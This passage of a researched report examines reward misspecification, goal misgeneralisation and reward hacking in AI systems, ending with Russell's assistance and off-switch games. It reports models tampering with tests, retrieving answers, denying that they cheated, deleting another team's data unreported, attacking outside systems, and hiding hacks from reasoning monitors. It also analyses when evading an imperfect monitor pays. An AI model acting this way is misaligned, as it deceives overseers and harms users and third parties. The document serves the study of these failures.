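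Language models raise a different difficulty, which the essay mentions but does not analyse. The rubbish robot starts with no concept of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to reinforce. A language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, and it may already produce sentences such as "the grader will probably check this". If these sentences precede high scores, the update strengthens them as it would any other output. For this reason, Turner now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he once did, though he still expects that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. The essay is right that a wish for reward does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but finding out whether a particular training run produces one requires experiments.

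### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on the gap between reward and goal uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the wall.

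This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the taxi that learned to head for parked aircraft. The reward was correct, but during training the agent earned just as much of it by going right. The result is also a problem for the view that training instils a desire for reward, because the agent ran past the coin even though the coin still gave the reward.

In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding lava and monsters, rather than from seeking the coin. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

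More varied training helps. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed the coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere at all. A modest amount of variety was enough, which is encouraging, but the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate. With a language model, the rival goals may include getting high marks from whatever program grades its work, which is much harder to separate from doing the work well.

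### When breaking a rule pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses a current version of the problem. In the setting, an agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects that it has violated a safety instruction. If g is the extra reward that a violation brings, p the probability of detection and c the penalty, a violation pays on average when

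g > p × c

Suppose a mission is worth 10 points. An agent that respects the rules completes it 60 per cent of the time, for an average of 6 points, and one that breaks a rule completes it 90 per cent of the time, for an average of 9. If a detected violation is penalised 20 points and the monitor detects 10 per cent of violations, the expected penalty is 2, so breaking a rule averages 7 points and respecting the rules averages 6. The two averages are equal when the monitor detects 15 per cent of violations. At 20 per cent, breaking a rule averages 5 points, so the agent scores higher by respecting the rules.

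The detection rate can change during training. Suppose it starts at 20 per cent, so that training at first favours obedience, and falls to 10 per cent as the agent becomes more capable. The same rewards then favour violation. This is why Baum argues that more training can make a system less safe, whereas under a sound method it would make the system safer. A better monitor raises the detection rate and helps for a while, but the agent still has an incentive to avoid detection.

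Baum also concludes that such an agent would treat a rule as an obstacle, and respect it only when the penalty for breaking it is high enough. A rule against entering a certain computer is evidence that whoever wrote it also doesn't want anyone to tamper with that computer by other means. An agent that learned only from the rewards above would have no use for that evidence.

The same analysis applies to reasoning that nobody scores. A language-model agent writes out its thoughts before it acts, and a policy-gradient update raises or lowers the probability of the whole sequence of thoughts and actions. If the thought "this rule can't be meant for a case like mine" tends to come before actions that score 7 points, and "I had better stop and ask" before actions that score 6, the first thought becomes more common. Baum calls this motivated reasoning. Judging by its written reasoning, the agent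 could end up sincerely arguing that what it is about to do is allowed.

None of this requires the agent to have reward as its goal, so Baum and Turner do not really conflict. Baum's inequality describes which behaviour the training algorithm strengthens, and Turner describes how that changes the network. In both accounts, an update can strengthen a violation only if the agent commits one during training, and a model that starts out very unlikely to commit one may never do so. Baum's inequality gives the direction of the training pressure but not how far it moves a particular system.

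Separate alignment training might create that reluctance, but Baum worries that an agent able to tell alignment exercises from real tasks can learn to respect the rules only in the exercises. It would then answer questions about safety rules very well but break those rules during real tasks.

Raising the penalty c to 40 would halve the detection rate needed for obedience to give more reward on average, but *TAP* (2026) points out that a larger penalty may barely affect training under GRPO, a common policy-gradient method for language models. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and rescales the rewards within each group to a standard spread. If one attempt in a group of eight incurs a huge penalty and the others score about the same as each other, its rescaled score is close to −2.65 whether the penalty was 200 or 2 million. When nothing goes wrong in a group, there is no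 penalty, and training still rewards the agent for acting without checking first. *TAP* proposes comparing policies by their worst outcomes instead of their average.

### Measuring what a system pursues

The reward used in training does not show which goal a system learned, so researchers have to examine the system itself. They can start by watching its behaviour, but an agent that fails to reach a goal may have that goal and lack the ability, and one with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

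Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares on a side and from open floors to mazes. The model made ten attempts on each of ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones.

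The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model also made mistakes when keys were useless. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key. An ideal pursuer of the goal square would ignore the key, but the model behaved more as if it had learned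 from many games that keys are useful.

Arghal and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to recover information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been sensible given an inaccurate map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

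This is decent evidence that a language model can pursue a goal in more than a figurative sense, though only for one model on small grids that it could see in full. Arghal and colleagues chose full visibility partly because even frontier models did badly when they could see only part of the grid. The prompt also supplied the goal, so the experiment doesn't show which goals a model has after training when no prompt supplies one.

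Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested that more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model do what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and developers agree, so the researchers gave models false beliefs about a disagreement between them.

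The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one harmless coding style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then tends to use the style that graders prefer according to its documents, the model favours graders' preferences over users'. The researchers used documents because a model given the grader's preference in a prompt may treat the prompt as a test.

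They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right one. Then they applied it to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

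They also tried a conflict that matters. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended heavily on the belief that honesty would score well.

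This goes further than one would expect from Turner's essay, but it is not wireheading, because the model followed what it took to be the grader's preferences and did not try to seize the grader. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Their evidence on training over time comes from a single run on mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

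In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the finding. Olmo's training may have been different or lighter. The documents may also not have had their intended effect on the model, since Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

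Some apparent score-seeking disappears after a small clarification. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification. Two of the seven models followed the specification, and the other five cheated in 88 per cent of the comparable attempts. When the researchers added one sentence on which of the two took priority, none of the seven cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. If the five models had a fixed desire to pass tests, they should have kept cheating. The models may still have read the added sentence as a clue to what the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues built their method to remove this kind of ambiguity.

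### What survives if the learned goal is different

The claims about proxies still apply to training even if a trained system's goal can differ from its reward. Training strengthens behaviour that exploits errors in the reward, whether or not anything in the network represents reward.

The claims about extremes are weaker than they first appeared, because the proof that an optimiser drives every omitted good to its minimum assumes that the machine itself keeps pushing the proxy upwards. A network that has learned habits which earned reward in training may push the proxy no further than those habits happen to. If the CoinRun agent had a goal, it was badly wrong, yet the only result was that the agent jumped against a wall. Wireheading is also only one of several possibilities. It would require a system that had learned to consult its grader and preferred a high score to doing the task, and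 none of these experiments found one.

A machine could resist correction whether its goal is to get reward, collect coins or tidy rooms, because survival helps with all three. But it would have to pursue that goal persistently and over a long period, and a model that walks across a small grid is weak evidence that a machine does this.

A system whose goal is something other than reward is harder to correct in one respect. A system whose goal was reward would change its behaviour as soon as it learned that its designers had repaired a faulty reward function. One whose goal is tidy rooms has no such reason to change, and by Turner's reasoning it might try to avoid being retrained.

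Bostrom and Russell's conclusion that designers must get the objective right before they switch the machine on therefore needs revising. Getting the objective right is not enough, because CoinRun's designers did so and still got an agent that ran to the wall. Getting it slightly wrong need not be fatal, since a network may learn roughly what its designers meant from a reward that only approximates it. But designers can't tell from the reward alone whether the network has learned what they meant.

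## Evidence from deployed and experimental systems

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Earlier, in 2016, OpenAI researchers observed an agent that learned exactly what its reward favoured, but the reward itself was wrong.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, as most human players try to do. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for getting round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

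Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which means points given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such points can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, designers assign a number Φ to every situation, and a step from situation s to situation s′ earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is the boat's distance along the course in metres. Advancing 100 metres earns 100 points and drifting back 100 metres loses them, so a full circle earns nothing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that bonuses of this form never change which policy is best. Such bonuses would have removed the incentive to circle, but somebody would still have had to write a main reward for finishing the race.

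The boat example is clear evidence for premises 2 and 3, because the proxy was wrong and a better optimiser made the mismatch obvious. It does not support premise 4, because nothing in the game let the boat resist correction, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling.

### Do recommenders make people predictable?

Russell's example of the click-maximising social-media feed is much more serious, because billions of people use such feeds. There is fairly good evidence that these feeds show people material they don't want, and mixed evidence on whether they change political views. There is very little evidence for Russell's claim that they change people's preferences in ways that make their clicks easier to predict.

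For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users to rate tweets that the algorithm had picked for them and tweets that a chronological feed would have shown. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked, which makes this an ordinary and moderate proxy failure.

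The largest experiment on attitudes found no such harm. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election, and moved some of them to a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, so the usual algorithm was evidently good at holding attention. But their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking during the study, so the comparison group may not have seen the usual feed.

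Switching an algorithm off may also be a poor way to measure the effects of switching it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, with nearly 5,000 American users over seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Users who moved the other way did not shift back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

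This is the best evidence that a commercial feed can change what people think, but it doesn't fit Russell's mechanism very well. If the algorithm pushed each user further in their own direction, hostility between the parties should have grown, but it did not change significantly. The order of posts can affect hostility, at least briefly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Feelings towards the other party moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers chose the ranking.

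The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. Systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period learned to shift those preferences. This shows that the incentive exists if real users are as malleable as the simulated ones. Many real recommenders mostly predict the next click, so they have less incentive to change users' preferences. But a company that keeps whichever version raises engagement over several months could select for the same effect without planning it.

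Recommenders illustrate how a crude proxy can do harm at scale. Russell makes the stronger claim that they already change people in order to score better. A direct test would compare how predictable people's clicks become under each kind of feed. None of these experiments measured that, so his claim remains a plausible hypothesis.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Language models provide far more evidence, because developers give them so many tasks that a program can mark. A coding agent typically gets credit when its code passes automated tests, but the user wants code that works. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that raised their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code, or by finding an existing solution. METR had tried to make the instructions clear and the tasks hard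 to cheat.

Misunderstanding cannot explain all of this. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces what happened when METR varied the instructions:

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
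| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

In a larger experiment, instructions helped more than this, though not enough. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. The models were meant to solve each task themselves, but the score depended only on whether they submitted the right answer. When the prompt did not warn against cheating, they passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but honestly solved only 26.1 per cent. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from files belonging to the test itself.

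The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a warning made cheating more common.

Bostrom's argument depends on cases like these, where the rule was clear. In the earlier experiment, where one added sentence ended the cheating, the agents had real doubt about what people wanted. Still, a warning that removes about three-quarters of the cheating is hard to explain if the model gives no weight to what people want, unless it takes the warning as a clue to how its work will be graded.

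The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. AISI counted a model as cheating if the model went beyond the task's scope or broke the rules, for instance by attacking a system that was not the target. 茄子 (2026), in the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates of attempted cheating for all five models: 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 attempts), 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

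AISI cautioned that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. This seems right, since a model can produce a false denial for the same reason it produces a false solution. But it also means that people can't rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated.

How often models cheat depends so heavily on the test that no single figure means much. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to skip verification or tamper with the scoring. Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a model in DeepSeek's R1 family. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to fix software bugs. According to the audit, Opus had retrieved a known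 solution in 63 per cent of the successful attempts.

Some cheating goes well beyond the test. Rogero describes agents that looked for workarounds after developers blocked their access to published answers. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of several victims, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. The models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

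Cheating also occurs outside tests, though its frequency is harder to measure. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 1,566 as overeagerness, the most common label. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't show how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post about an agent that did its job. They do suggest that reward hacking is a fairly small part of what annoys users.

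### Bad proxies and learned habits

Training directly rewarded the boat for circling, but AISI's tests don't update the model, so any cheating on them must come from what the model learned earlier. The tests are therefore evidence of a habit, and perhaps a goal, but we have to infer which rewards produced it.

A case from OpenAI in 2026 is easier to trace. To give its models more personality, the company trained a reward model to recognise a "Nerdy" persona. This proxy happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Rogero recounts that the language model learned to mention them, and that OpenAI then used some of that model's answers to train later models, which also became fixated on creatures.

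Rogero also classifies the behaviour of a medical system trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays as reward hacking. The system relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the scan, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. In this report's terms, this is closer to goal misgeneralisation. The labels were a reasonable statement of what the designers wanted, but the system could predict them partly by identifying the hospital rather than the disease.

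Reinforcement learning seems to make language models cheat more often. Thaman found higher rates of cheating among models that had more of this training, but the models also differ in other ways, so this is only a correlation. In 72 per cent of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

A flawed reward does not always teach a model to cheat. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat by reinforcement learning, and they suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised it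 much more readily than Qwen 3 did. This fits the account in which an update can strengthen only what a model already does, and it means that the same bad proxy can be harmful for one model but not for another.

The most worrying form of generalisation is from cheating to other misbehaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its production models. By Rogero's account, models that learned to cheat also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded them for sabotage. A designer who looked only at the faulty reward would have predicted code that passes its tests but doesn't work, a much smaller problem.

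Anthropic first tried the usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

"Inoculation prompting" worked better. During training, the developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still exploit the flawed tests, but it is then following instructions, and the wider misbehaviour is much less likely to follow. If this explanation is right, the wider misbehaviour comes from learning to do something forbidden, rather than from the exploit itself. Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why the method works and that later work found gaps in it. The method also doesn't fix the proxy, but changes what the model learns from its faults, which the standard argument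 hardly covers.

Models can pick up cheating from each other without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. They were supposed to solve a problem, but an automated check decided which submissions passed. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

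Labelling a cheat as rejected did little to deter agents, most of whom copied it anyway. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The high rates partly reflect the set-up, since an agent that learns its employer accepts such work may reasonably conclude that the visible tests are the real standard. But that cannot explain why agents copied rejected work.

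### A penalty on the wrong text

A penalty for cheating during training can itself be a bad proxy. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was wrongly applied to the model's written reasoning. The developers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty rewarded reasoning that didn't look like taking one.

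According to the results Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reward could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

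If the features of the solutions track the actual number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged progress by the 61 per cent drop would have thought the problem was mostly solved when it was getting worse.

This is one small run, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But it is unusually good evidence, because the comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence. The result also agrees with Baum's analysis of how training shapes written reasoning. The model need not have intended to hide anything.

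### Do lower rates count against the theory?

In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures behind these reports come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking and defending AI systems. The tracker's reward-hacking test runs agents in 25 scenarios and measures the average share of runs in which they cheat.

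*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times by Gray Swan. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

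The seven models with the lowest rates, out of 20, all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These rates come from the tracker and from a Ukrainian news report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
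| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The averages don't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model would score 4 per cent if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated 4 per cent of the time in all 25, and the second pattern would be much harder to guard against.

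The table also compares developers at one moment, so it does not show that cheating has fallen. The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models suggests a fall at Google, though these are different kinds of model. AISI's rates for three successive OpenAI models (14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent) show no clear trend. Studies also conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two in which more capable models mostly did cheat more, each with one developer's models as an exception, and one that found the opposite.

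Still, the low rates are evidence that a frontier model does not have to cheat whenever it can. Every model had the same opportunities to cheat, and some almost never did. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't have trained their models on the answers or fixed the particular loopholes. AISI likewise concluded that cheating depends largely on the techniques used to train a model, including alignment training, and not just on its capability.

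The implications of a low cheating rate for the theory depend on how the developers achieved it. They may have repaired their training rewards. The Qwen team at Alibaba added a blocker that stopped its coding agents from fetching published answers during training. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks and turned them into a checklist for designers. If cheating no longer earns reward in training, then by premise 3 models should learn less of it. A low rate would then be a success for specification and would not count against the theory.

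Developers may instead have penalised the cheating they caught. This can also lower the measured rate, but Google's run shows that it may do so partly by making cheating harder to detect. Gray Swan can count only the cheating it detects. However, its scenarios check what agents did as well as what they wrote, so undetected cheating is less likely to explain the whole difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent.

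A model that trained extensively on rewards it could easily have hacked, knew how to hack them, and still didn't would be evidence against the theory. EleutherAI's difficulty with Qwen 3 is weak evidence of this kind. Nobody outside the companies that make the best-scoring models can tell whether those models meet these conditions, because the companies have not published which loopholes the training contained.

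Another test of the same family of models had less favourable results. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations in September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised activity more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem by the later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Thaman's finding that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may resume cheating on harder ones suggests another possible explanation. The rate of 0.8 per cent may therefore reflect the difficulty of the 25 scenarios as much as the model's behaviour.

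The record counts against the strongest form of Bostrom and Russell's conclusion, that any mismatch between proxy and intention is enough for disaster. Most of these systems had faulty proxies, but most of the damage was small, and developers often found a repair once they noticed the fault. They were sometimes slow to notice. By Rogero's account, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months during training, and the company found out only when the system crashed.

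## Russell's remedy: a machine uncertain about the objective

Most of the failures so far involve a machine that scores well on an objective somebody fixed in advance. Russell would keep the machine that maximises but leave it unsure what it is maximising. His *Human Compatible* gives three principles for designers:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
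2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from what people do.

"Preferences" here covers everything people care about. If you could watch films of two lives you might lead, your preference would be the life you would choose. Russell wants the machine to learn these preferences without adopting them. A robot should learn that he wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself. It also shouldn't copy what people do. A machine that watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's education should learn that he wants them educated, and look for a way to help that harms nobody.

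### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. Researchers now call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) for how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions
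- a set Θ of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the human's
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which pays both players the same amount
- a prior P₀, which gives the starting probability of each initial state and each θ
- a discount factor γ

The human knows θ and the robot does not. Each sees what the other does, and the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

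The last term is the robot's belief before the human acted. The term before it models how people act by giving the probability that someone with preferences θ would do what the human just did. The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its new beliefs.

Russell's paperclip game shows what this adds to merely watching people. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would then make 90 more staples, worth $49.50, when 50 of each would be worth $50. So she makes one of each, giving up 10 cents on her own items to gain 50 cents on Robbie's. In equilibrium she does this whenever she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and Robbie infers from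 her choice that her value is in that range. An observer who assumed that Harriet was working alone would misread her choice.

### The off-switch game

The best-known result about assistance games concerns the off switch. In Russell's version, Robbie could book Harriet an expensive hotel but doesn't know whether she would like it at that price. As far as he knows, its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. He has three options:

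- If he books it, the expected value is 10, the middle of the range.
- If he switches himself off, the value is 0.
- If he proposes the booking and waits, Harriet accepts when the value is positive and otherwise switches him off. She accepts with a probability of 60 per cent, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Robbie does best by leaving the decision to Harriet. He gains 8 over booking because there is a 40 per cent chance that the booking is harmful, with an average value of −20, and Harriet would stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. Unlike the coffee robot, which had a reason to disable its off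 switch, Robbie has a reason to keep his.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 18 − 26e

This is more than 10 only if e is below 8/26, or about 31 per cent. Harriet could be wrong about more than a quarter of such bookings and Robbie should still ask her. But the margin shrinks quickly as he becomes more confident that she will like the hotel:

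| Robbie's range for the value | Booking | Waiting, if Harriet never errs | Error rate above which he books |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

In the last row, Robbie is sure the booking won't be bad for Harriet, so he gains nothing by asking. Any chance of a wrong answer is a reason not to ask.

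The second row comes from Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). It is somewhat harsh, because it assumes that Harriet is as likely to be wrong about a terrible hotel as about a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. For such a person, the threshold rises from 1.2 per cent to about 8 per cent of all answers, but it still falls to zero as Robbie becomes certain.

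Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But Robbie's decision to wait depends on how confident he is, whether or not he is right. Making him as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because he would then be too unsure to do anything useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

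### Confident and wrong

Robbie becomes more confident as he learns, so Russell asks whether he will eventually stop deferring to Harriet, and describes two ways this could happen. If Robbie's prior gives some probability to Harriet's true preferences, he will become certain of them, and she will never want to switch him off. But if the prior rules them out, he will become certain of something false. For example, if Robbie is sure that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, and she actually values them at 12, he will settle on 25 and behave like a machine with a fixed, wrong objective.

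Russell's solution is for the machine never to rule out anything a person might care about, which is hard to do. Suppose Robbie's list of Harriet's possible concerns about the climate includes sea level, rainfall and deforestation, but not the colour of the sky. He will turn the sky orange if that slightly improves the rest. This is the omitted-variable problem again, but the variable is now missing from Robbie's prior. Russell suggests that a machine could infer missing concerns from human choices it can't otherwise explain, but in 2019 he knew of no working example.

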